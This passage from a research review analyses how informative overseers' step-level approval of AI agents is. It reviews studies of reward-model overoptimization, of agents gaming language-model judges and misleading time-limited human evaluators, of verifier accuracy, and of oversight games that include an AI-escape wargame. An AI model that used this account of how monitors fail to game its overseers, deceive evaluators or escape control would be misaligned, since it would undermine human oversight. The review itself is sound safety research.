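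Being able to check claims should help more. The participants in 2026 could barely tell which persuaders were inaccurate. The correlation between a persuader's share of false claims and the participant's feeling that the persuader had made things up was 0.05. An overseer with time, documents and a search engine could do much better. Khan's language-model judges were more accurate with verified quotes than with arguments alone. But checking catches false statements more easily than omissions, and omissions caused most of the human judges' mistakes.

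An overseer can also limit the length of explanations, ask questions and take its time, which would remove some of the agent's advantage in speed and volume. Still, the AI that was held to human length and speed persuaded as well as coached elite debaters, and Kenton's judges were equally convinced by right and wrong answers even though the instructions limited consultants to 150 words per turn. More rounds of questions made language-model judges more accurate in Khan's experiments, but Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

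Persuasion can fade over time, but usually too late to help the overseer. In the 2026 follow-up, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters a great deal for elections, but an overseer usually rates a step soon after reading the explanation, when persuasion is near its strongest. Training uses that rating even if the overseer later changes their mind.

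Judging many steps by the same agent could help or hurt the overseer. It may come to recognize arguments the agent often uses, especially if it learns how earlier steps turned out. But the persuaders in the opinion studies were strangers to their listeners, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. If nine of an agent's ten steps are good, the overseer has good reason to trust it, and that trust makes the overseer more likely to approve the bad one. Training also gives the agent far more information about one overseer than a persuader gets about a stranger. The small benefit from personal information found in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that an agent would gain little by adapting to its overseer.

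The inference is weakest when the overseer sees only the action. A click or a database change contains no argument, so the agent has to rely on its knowledge of the task and its predictions of the overseer's verdict. Khan and colleagues tested something similar by letting consultants supply quotes from the story but no arguments. GPT-4 Turbo judged much more accurately from quotes alone than from quotes and arguments together, apparently because the arguments helped wrong consultants more than right ones. An overseer might likewise read the test results and files behind a step and ignore the agent's commentary, as long as the agent doesn't choose which results and files the overseer sees.

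That separation is impossible when the step is itself a piece of writing, such as a research summary or a legal memo. Its claims are selected and phrased for a reader, so an overseer cannot read the step without also reading the argument. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the loan summaries swayed a decision through tone alone.

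## Do more capable agents exploit a fixed overseer more when trained on its approval?

Training can push an agent further towards whatever its overseer rewards without making it better at the task. Capability and the amount of optimization against the overseer are therefore separate quantities, although they often rise together. If a large agent games its overseer more than a small one after a month of training, it may be better at finding the overseer's mistakes, or it may just learn faster and so have optimized more against the overseer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare agents of different ability after equal amounts of optimization, and also follow a single agent as optimization continues.

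### Optimizing one agent for longer

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect for every reply, so the team treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the replies' true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's choices between pairs of replies, and a proxy then acted as the overseer.

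Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the agent writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks its favourite, so the agent itself learns nothing. In reinforcement learning, the agent trains on the proxy's scores. They measured the amount of optimization as $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's original and optimized behaviour. True quality, relative to the starting point, followed

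$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both values depend on the optimization method. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, quality peaks at distance $d=\alpha/2\beta$, after rising by $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so anyone who watched only approval would see steady improvement.

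Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it also fit results up to $n=60{,}000$. This is a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because $d$ grows very slowly with $n$, from about 2.4 at $n=1{,}000$ to about 3.2 at $n=60{,}000$.

If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of value, as in the simplest version of the model $A=V+E$, true quality would rise more slowly than approval but never fall. Gao and colleagues suggest that true quality fell mainly because optimization produced replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer replies were consistently better in the training data, the proxy would keep giving longer replies higher scores even after extra length stopped helping.

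Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the agent could go further before quality fell, and it reached a higher peak. More training comparisons helped the proxy too, although fewer than about 2,000 achieved almost nothing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far the data can take an agent. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most about

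$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence (the same quantity as $d^2$), $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible replies relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among replies. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, further optimization has nothing left to draw on. The logarithm makes progress expensive. If $pM$ is a thousand, doubling the greatest possible gain takes a $pM$ of about a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model well, but Aouad and colleagues used the same agent throughout, so their result describes the overseer's side only.

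This rise and fall can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao's reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the agent directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the ground truth.

These curves also help interpret the independent test of MONA with learned approval. Heath built the learned overseer from two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability that a move was part of the intended behaviour and the other the probability that it was part of cheating. Approval was the first probability minus the second. Heath varied the amount of training data, how the probabilities were adjusted and the number of moves the agent optimized over. The agent did not return to heavy cheating in any version, but most settings had only one run, and even the longest run, at 3,072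 steps, left little time for gaming that appears late in training. Heath also warns that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent.

### Larger agents under the same overseer

Gao and colleagues also trained agents of two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. The larger agent started with better replies and gained less from training. Contrary to the team's expectations, true quality peaked at almost the same $d$ for both agents, and the gap between the proxy score and the gold score was also almost the same. The larger agent, five times the size of the smaller one, did not exploit the proxy more at equal optimization. The result was similar with a much larger proxy.

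This was a brief test of only two agent sizes, and Gao and colleagues call for a more detailed one. They also caution that their agents were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for agents that can.

In a newer study covering a slightly wider range, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Scale AI to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model checked the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. The reward was the weighted share of criteria the model considered met. Three stronger models then marked the same answers as a reference. The researchers counted how often all three rejected a criterion that the training judge had only just begun to credit the agent with meeting.

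With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and a 7-billion-parameter agent, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. When the researchers repeated the medical training with agents of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the larger agents exploited the judge about as much as the small one did.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used much smaller agents, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The agents solved school mathematics problems, and a language-model judge rated each solution without seeing the correct answer. For each pairing of agent and judge, Wang set the approval threshold so that 80% of right answers initially passed, then tracked how many wrong answers passed. Wang paired four of the judges with both agents.

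| Judge | Wrong answers approved, 0.5B agent (start → steps 101–150) | Wrong answers approved, 1.5B agent (start → steps 101–150) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% → 91% | 54% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% → 47% | 22% → 54% |

Before training against the judges, all four judges approved more of the larger agent's wrong answers than the smaller agent's. As a result, the strongest judge's likelihood ratio was 5.0 with the smaller agent and 3.7 with the larger one. The larger agent may write more plausible mistakes, or it may fail mostly on harder problems, where mistakes are harder to see. Training did not give the larger agent a consistent additional advantage. It finished with a higher false approval rate than the smaller agent under one judge and a lower rate under another, and the other two judges ended up approving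 nearly all wrong answers from both agents.

These three studies, all of which concern approval from models, suggest that modest increases in an agent's size make little difference to how far training can exploit a fixed overseer. Size may still change which faults the agent picks up. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. An overseer would probably notice such crude faults more easily.

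### Loopholes that only larger agents found

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt got a seemingly opposite result in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They scored agents automatically, with no overseer giving approval. In simulation, the agents managed road traffic, an epidemic and a diabetic patient's insulin, and they also played an Atari game. The researchers wrote nine proxy scores that differed from the true objective, and for each they trained agents whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger agents tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. The true score fell with size for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly at some size.

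In one case, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true objective included short journey times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small agents merged their cars, which slowed the others slightly. Above a certain size, agents parked their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the motorway, but it also raised the average journey time. Studying only the smaller agents would have given little warning of this behaviour.

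The two results differ partly because of what each team held constant. Gao and colleagues compared agents that had moved equally far from their original behaviour, while Pan and colleagues compared agents at the end of training. Pan and colleagues use "optimization power" to cover model size, training time, precision of control and quality of observation, so a larger agent in their study may also have been optimized more thoroughly.

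They also varied some of these separately. In the Atari game, one proxy penalized jerky movement too lightly. It was not among the five that led to misalignment, and extra capability apparently did no harm with it, but training a single agent on it for long enough lowered the true score.

Whether greater capability helps an agent exploit an overseer also depends on the kind of fault. If a proxy overrates long replies, any agent that can write more can exploit it, so larger agents have no special access to the fault. Stopping cars on the slip road, however, was a different policy from merging them, and only the larger agents found it. Gao's fivefold range could easily have missed a threshold like this, or there may have been no threshold. Both results can hold if agents of any size learn through training to exploit an overseer's gradual, obvious biases, while finding hidden loopholes depends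 on ability.

More capable agents did not always do worse on the true objective. When the Atari proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger agents flew better, stayed alive longer and usually earned more points in the real game, although a few instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start. Pan and colleagues trained their agents on rewards summed over many steps, so some of the loopholes may be multi-step hacks that MONA would discourage. The abrupt changes they found therefore warn of a possible risk with single-step approval but don't measure it.

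### Time-limited human evaluators

Language models have their own faults as judges, so it matters whether training has the same effect on human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after training.

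People could not rate every output during training, so the reward approximated their approval. For the reading questions, it came from a reward model trained either on human ratings of arguments about such questions or on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, it was given automatically to programs that passed the two easiest tests available, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

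The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more money for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it considerably changed the evaluators' verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False approval rate, before → after | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
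|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. Their approval had probably become misleading. If they had approved right and wrong answers equally often, at 65.1%, and a share $c$ of the answers had been right, their error rate would have been

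$$0.349\,c+0.651\,(1-c)$$

This equals 58.5% when $c$ is about 22%. If the share of right answers is larger, the observed error rate implies a likelihood ratio below 1. The share probably is larger, because a model choosing between two options should be right far more than 22% of the time. For programming, the same calculation gives a ratio above 1 whatever the share, so approval still favoured correct programs. Both conclusions are rough, because Wen and colleagues measured false approval only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

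The evaluators were at least as careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all of the evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

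As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with rewards for actual correctness, and had people judge 160 of the original 250 questions. The models gave correct answers more often, and false approvals rose much less than when the reward imitated human approval. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the faulty reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. In the reading task, part of the difference arose because the control didn't reward good explanations, so evaluators often answered that they were unsure, which did not count as approval.

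These figures may partly reflect the evaluators' time limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the people who established the correct answers had no time limit. Evaluators with an hour per question might have caught many of the errors, but Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits or more capable evaluators.

The study covers one size of agent trained under one kind of evaluator, so it gives a single point for each task. A scaling curve would require repeating the experiment with several sizes of agent or several grades of evaluator. The models got better at winning approval without getting much better at the task, so the results mostly show the effect of optimization at a roughly constant level of task ability.

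### Stronger judges and the gap

Changing the overseer has made more difference than changing the agent's size. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of new credits that the reference judges rejected stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions, with no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits overall.

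Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They credited a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, read claims into the answer that it did not make, or accepted a related claim instead of the required one. These proportions hardly changed during training, which suggests that the agents exploited the judges' existing mistakes more often and did not discover new kinds.

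Using a stronger judge in training did not fix the rubric's flaws. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong judges preferred the trained agent's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they did not. The trained agent covered more points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise.

A larger judge may also only delay gaming. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), three agents trained against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that gave scores without reasoning first. With larger judges, gaming generally began later and quality peaked higher. But by the end, every agent was gaming its judge severely, according to a stronger model used as the gold standard, and most had reached the top mark of 9. Mahmoud's figures for GPT-OSS-120B might therefore be steady because of when training stopped.

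The type of error an overseer makes can matter as much as its strength. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent against several faulty checkers and used an exact program to record the true score of every output. Faults that preserved the ranking of outputs did no harm, and one of the harmless checkers was a language-model judge. Training against checkers that erred towards acceptance lowered the true score. Most of this evidence concerns automatic scoring, but the same logic applies to approval, because an agent can only learn to exploit an overseer that sometimes ranks a worse step above a better one.

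Wang mainly asked whether the speed of gaming depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between judge and agent. Wang defined this gap as how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones minus how often the agent is right, both on a log-odds scale. Wang planned two comparisons in which these explanations lead to opposite predictions. In one, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over its 0.5-billion-parameter agent than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over its 1.5-billion-parameter agent. If the gap determined the speed of gaming, the smaller judge should have taken at least as long to be fooled. Instead, its agent fooled it 3.5 times sooner and to a greater extent.

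The second comparison gave the same result. Over all 12 pairings, the final extent of gaming correlated more strongly with the judge's ability (rank correlation −0.69) than with the capability gap (−0.30), although 12 pairings are too few to separate the two statistically. In the worst case, with a 1-billion-parameter judge and the 0.5-billion-parameter agent, the judge approved nearly all of the agent's answers on new problems while the agent's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

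In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the agent. In the other, the judge had 0.6 billion parameters and the agent 1.5 billion, and Wang found no sign that this size gap made gaming faster. But their abilities were almost equal, since the judge could solve 58.5% of the problems and the agent 61%.

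## At what gap does step-level approval stop being informative?

Wang's experiments could not test a wide capability gap. Other researchers have paired overseers with much stronger agents, but did not train those agents on the overseers' approval. Their results show how informative approval is before optimization makes it less reliable.

### Mistakes that nobody optimized

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models in every pairing, with each model serving as both agent and overseer. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The agents answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 ordinary-language reasoning questions. The overseer saw the question and the agent's worked answer, but not the correct answer. It wrote out its reasoning and then judged the agent's answer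 correct or incorrect.

The overseers approved a larger share of wrong answers from stronger agents. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Approval rates for correct answers changed much less, and were mostly above 70%, approaching 100% for the strongest agents.

If the overseer, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 90% of the right answers from Llama 3.1 8B, it was 2.8 times as likely to approve a right answer from that agent as a wrong one. For the stronger agent, Qwen3-32B, this likelihood ratio could not exceed 1.2, even if the overseer approved every right answer. Approval would therefore raise the chance that an answer is right from 50% to 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 50% to at most 55% for Qwen3-32B.

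This happened even though the agent's lead wasn't enormous. Qwen3-32B has fewer parameters than Qwen2.5-72B, but it is newer and better at mathematics. It solved about 60% of one group of hard problems, while Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%.

Zhou and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation for Wang's results, that stronger agents make their mistakes on harder problems. They measured false approval only on problems that every agent sometimes got wrong, and took one wrong answer per problem from each agent. These problems are probably harder than average, so overseers may do better on ordinary ones, but the comparison between agents is fair.

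Zhou and colleagues had another model search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing conclusions. Such errors became rarer as agents became more capable. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to find the chance that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction. Stronger agents tended to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the incomplete list, so there was no contradiction to detect.

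The pattern also held for two overseers that reasoned at length before deciding, for a model with 235 billion parameters, and for two other wordings of the overseer's instructions. None of the agents had trained against these overseers, so the false approval rate can rise with ability even when nothing rewards deception.

The likelihood ratio can also fall below 1 without any gaming. Zhou and colleagues found that overseers did worse than chance on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which had only three possible answers. Overseers often tried to solve the problem themselves and compared answers, but on these questions their own solutions were usually wrong. They then rejected right answers that disagreed with theirs and approved wrong answers that repeated their mistake. The questions were too hard for the overseer, regardless of how much more capable the agent was.

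### What a stronger overseer gains

Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, an overseer's accuracy rose almost linearly with its ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. On easy problems, two overseers that could both solve nearly everything still differed by about 10 points in accuracy, so being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee that an overseer will notice a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

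Stronger overseers helped least when agents were strongest. Zhou and colleagues kept only the answers an overseer approved and compared the share of correct answers before and after. With strong agents, filtering raised that share by at most about 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o as overseer raised it little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did. Filtering helped weaker agents more. Gemma 2 9B trailed the 27-billion-parameter version by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and by 2.5 points afterward.

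These overseers judged whole answers, whereas *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested approval of individual steps in mathematical proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts, most with advanced training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked enough support or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

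Pandit and colleagues then ran 29 automatic overseers on the same steps. The likelihood ratios and the final column below follow from their published rates.

| Overseer | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps approved | Likelihood ratio | Correct steps among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 4.4 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 21.4% | 4.1 | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 38.3% | 2.5 | 77% |
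| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 1.7 | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 89.9% | 1.1 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.4% | 86.8% | 0.97 | 57% |

Weak overseers failed mainly by approving almost everything. Of the steps that Llama 3.3 70B approves, 60% are correct, compared with 58% of all steps. Its rare rejections are still informative, because it rejects 10.1% of wrong steps and only 1.6% of correct ones. Neither approvals nor rejections from Qwen2.5 7B are informative.

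Pandit and colleagues also had the three proof-writing models check their own work. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, with few exceptions on individual problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that overseers may therefore not need to be as powerful as the best agents.

If 58% of an agent's steps are correct, an overseer that approves every step is also right 58% of the time, and its approval carries no information. Beating that figure is a low bar. Llama 3.3 70B did so by judging about 61% of all steps correctly, but its likelihood ratio was only 1.1. The ratios above 4 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much better evidence that a model can usefully check work at its own level. Even their results depended on which agent's work they checked. All three proof-writing models most easily caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three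 at writing proofs.

The ratio also depends on how much work each judgement covers. Pandit and colleagues counted a solution as approved only if the overseer approved every step. By that rule, GPT-5 approved 85.7% of correct solutions and 6.3% of flawed ones, a ratio of about 13.5. A flawed solution usually has several wrong steps, because each step built on an error is also wrong, and the overseer has to catch only one of them to reject the solution. An overseer that must rate each step before seeing the next has fewer chances to catch an error.

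Longer thinking helped overseers more than repeated quick verdicts. gpt-oss-120B scored 61 at its lowest reasoning effort and 75 at its highest, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines approval of correct steps with rejection of wrong ones. A majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

Shared blind spots could explain why voting failed. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models each mistake as having its own false approval rate. Suppose an overseer approves 20% of bad steps on average. If every bad step has a 20% chance of passing each check, only 4% pass two checks. If instead one bad step in five always passes and the others never do, 20% pass however often the overseer checks.

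### Oversight as a game with ratings

None of those agents was trying to fool anyone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied agents that had instructions to get past an overseer. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model two Elo scores, one for playing the overseer ($E_G$) and one for playing the agent ($E_H$). The overseer's chance of winning is

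$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, and each additional 400 points multiplies the higher scorer's odds of winning by ten. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9%. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of one agent's wrong answers and 17% of another's. By the same formula, the second agent had an advantage over the first equivalent to about 400 points.

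Skill at a particular game is not the same as general ability. Engels and colleagues propose that general ability $g$ makes no difference to the game score up to some level $g_1$, then raises it in a straight line, and stops mattering beyond a second level $g_2$:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

A toddler playing chess is on the lower plateau, and two perfect tic-tac-toe players, who always draw, are on the upper one. Between the plateaus, the slope $\alpha$ is the number of game points gained per point of general ability.

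Engels and colleagues first tried this on a simple counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' scores roughly followed the predicted shape, with a plateau once the models had found the known winning strategy.

The team measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. The 14 models ranged from 1103 points for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o.

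The slopes differed widely between the oversight games. In Mafia, the overseers were five villagers trying to identify one secret opponent. The opponent eliminated a villager each night, and everyone voted each day on whom to remove. Both sides played better as general ability rose, but the overseers gained more per point, so detection improved faster than deception.

In debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge chose between them. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, better judges won more often while the debaters' scores stayed flat. On BoolQ, another question set, ability made little difference to either side.

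In a wargame, the agent played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while an overseer tried to stop it. A third model narrated events over five rounds and decided whether the AI had escaped. Overseers did better as their general ability increased, but agents hardly improved with theirs. In a code-review game, general ability helped agents more than overseers, but only because stronger agents completed their task more often, not because overseers missed more of what those agents submitted.

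### The break-even gap for a fixed overseer

A simple calculation turns a slope into a break-even gap. Suppose that an overseer and an agent of equal general ability play the same game, and the overseer has a lead of $L$ game points. The overseer then stays the same while the agent gains $\Delta$ points of general ability, each worth $m$ game points. The agent is now $m\Delta-L$ game points ahead, so the overseer's chance of winning is

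$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(m\Delta-L)/400}}$$

The two sides are even when $m\Delta=L$, which gives

$$\Delta^{*}=\frac{L}{m}$$

With a lead of 300, the sides are even at a gap of 300 if the agent's slope is 1, and at a gap of 1,200 if it is 0.25. If the slope is 0, they are never even. These values are only illustrations, because Engels and colleagues graph their fitted slopes without stating the numbers.

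| General ability gap | Overseer's wins, slope 1 | Overseer's wins, slope 0.25 | Overseer's wins, slope 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 300 | 50% | 78% | 85% |
| 682 | 10% | 68% | 85% |
| 1,200 | 0.6% | 50% | 85% |

The overseer's win rate falls gradually through the break-even point. With a slope of 1, the overseer wins 57% of games when the gap is 50 points below break-even and 43% when it is 50 points above. The overseer still wins one game in ten at a gap of about 682, more than twice the break-even gap.

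The overseer's slope doesn't appear in the formula, because this overseer doesn't improve. Engels and colleagues recommend oversight games in which overseers gain a lot from extra ability and agents gain little. A steep overseer slope helps designers who can replace the overseer with a better one, but when the overseer is a person whose abilities stay the same, only the initial lead and the agent's slope matter.

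### When a 50% win rate means no information

In a debate between two equally likely answers, a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. A 50% win rate in such a debate means the judge's verdict carries no information, provided the judge doesn't know which side usually wins. In other games, an overseer can win half the time and still give informative approval.

Suppose every game contains a bad step, and the overseer wins by rejecting it. An overseer that wins half the games therefore approves 50% of bad steps. If it also approves 90% of good steps, the likelihood ratio of an approval is 1.8. The ratio falls to 1, making approval uninformative, only when the overseer also approves 90% of bad steps and so wins 10% of games. With a lead of 300 and a slope of 1, the overseer wins half the games at a gap of 300 and 10% at a gap of 682.

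For a true approval rate $t$, approval stops being informative at

$$\Delta_{\text{info}}=\frac{L+400\log_{10}\frac{t}{1-t}}{m}$$

This equals $L/m$ only when $t$ is 50%. $t$ can't be measured from games in which every step is bad, so their results alone don't show where approval stops being informative. An overseer also can't move the threshold to a larger gap simply by becoming more lenient. Leniency raises $t$, but it also lets more bad steps through, which reduces the lead $L$.

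The accuracy a checker needs to be useful also depends on the share of wrong answers. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper on how well language models generate and check facts, points out that a useful checker must be right more than 90% of the time if 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, but only more than 50% if half are wrong.

Mafia has a different baseline again. Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win their games other than debate, but this does not fit the rules they give for Mafia. Suppose that the group removes a random player each day. If the game starts at night, five players remain for the first vote and three for the second. The villagers therefore win with probability

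$$\frac15+\frac45\times\frac13=\frac{7}{15}$$

or about 47%. If the game starts with a day, they win 37.5% of the time. A villager team that wins 40% of its games may therefore have learned nothing from the discussion.

### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues also studied whether a chain of overseers could cover a gap that is too wide for one. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger agent. If it succeeds, that agent becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one, and so on. The chain works only if every overseer succeeds, so Engels and colleagues multiply the overseers' chances of winning to get the chain's chance of success. Adding an overseer makes each game easier for the overseers to win, but it also adds another game they could lose.

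For example, suppose overseers have a lead of 300 at equal ability, both slopes are 1, and the full gap is 600. A single overseer wins 15% of the time. With two links, each overseer faces a gap of 300 and wins half its games, so the chain succeeds 25% of the time. A chain of three links succeeds 26% of the time, and a chain of four succeeds 24% of the time. If agents had the advantage at equal ability, adding links would appear to lower the chance of success.

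The most quoted results from Engels and colleagues are for chains of overseers. At a general gap of 400, the chain with the best number of links succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia and 9.4% in the wargame. A single overseer facing the full gap can do no better, because the team included one-link chains when searching for the best number.

A chain's overall success rate doesn't show how informative each judgement is. If a chain with one link succeeds 51.7% of the time, its judge is right 51.7% of the time and the verdict is nearly worthless. With two equally reliable links, the same success rate means each judge is right about 72% of the time, which makes the likelihood ratio 2.6 when the judge favours neither side.

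In Mafia, a single team of villagers 400 points behind would win at most 13.5% of its games, far less often than it would by removing players at random. If the fitted lines hold at that gap, a strong enough opponent makes the villagers' discussion misleading, which would be equivalent to a likelihood ratio below 1.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the links fail independently. Engels and colleagues say that dependence could make errors better or worse. If the same weakness defeats several overseers, their failures occur together, and the whole chain succeeds more often than the product implies. But each link also assumes that an agent beaten in one game can be trusted as an overseer, and a win against it at Mafia or debate is weak evidence of that.

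### How far to trust the inputs

A gap of 400 points is wider than any that Engels and colleagues measured, since their strongest and weakest models were 274 points apart. Their results for chains extend the fitted lines beyond the data. They also assume that neither side reaches a plateau, although their own model includes one. Within the observed range, some of the lines are fitted to rather scattered data.

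Chatbot Arena scores are an especially awkward measure of ability for studying approval. People vote for the reply they prefer, so a model can gain points for being agreeable or presenting its answers well, as well as for being right. The general score may therefore already include some of the skill at winning approval that it is supposed to help predict. Engels and colleagues suspect this explains some of the deviations in the counting game, especially among weaker models.

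The scores measure how well models deceive when instructed to, without having been trained for it. Engels and colleagues would have preferred adversarially trained agents, but they could not fine-tune many of the commercial models. They left out Claude 3.5 Haiku because it refused to play the wargame so often.

Training can add to an agent's skill without changing its general ability, as it did for the programming agent of Wen and colleagues. If rejecting a wrong program counts as a win for the overseer, the rise in false approvals amounts to a gain of about 136 Elo points for that agent. Against an overseer with a 300-point lead, this gain would cut the break-even gap from 300 to 164 at slope 1, and from 1,200 to 656 at slope 0.25. Wang's 0.5-billion-parameter agent gained about 267 points against the strongest judge that both it and the larger agent faced, almost enough to cancel a 300-point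 lead. These conversions are rough, but they show that fits for untrained agents could greatly overestimate the break-even gap.

The wargame depended heavily on the narrator. Dr. Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot website, appeared in 12% of the transcripts as the scientist the AI was trying to manipulate. The narrator rated all the agents' strategies as roughly similar, which may be why the stronger agents did not win more often. An agent's flat score could therefore reflect the stories this narrator tends to generate. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

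The flat score for debaters is easier to explain, because a stronger model argued both sides and its extra skill helped the right answer as well as the wrong one. This slope, the most reassuring in the study, therefore depends on an opponent of equal skill, which ordinary step-by-step approval lacks.

### Whether there is a single threshold

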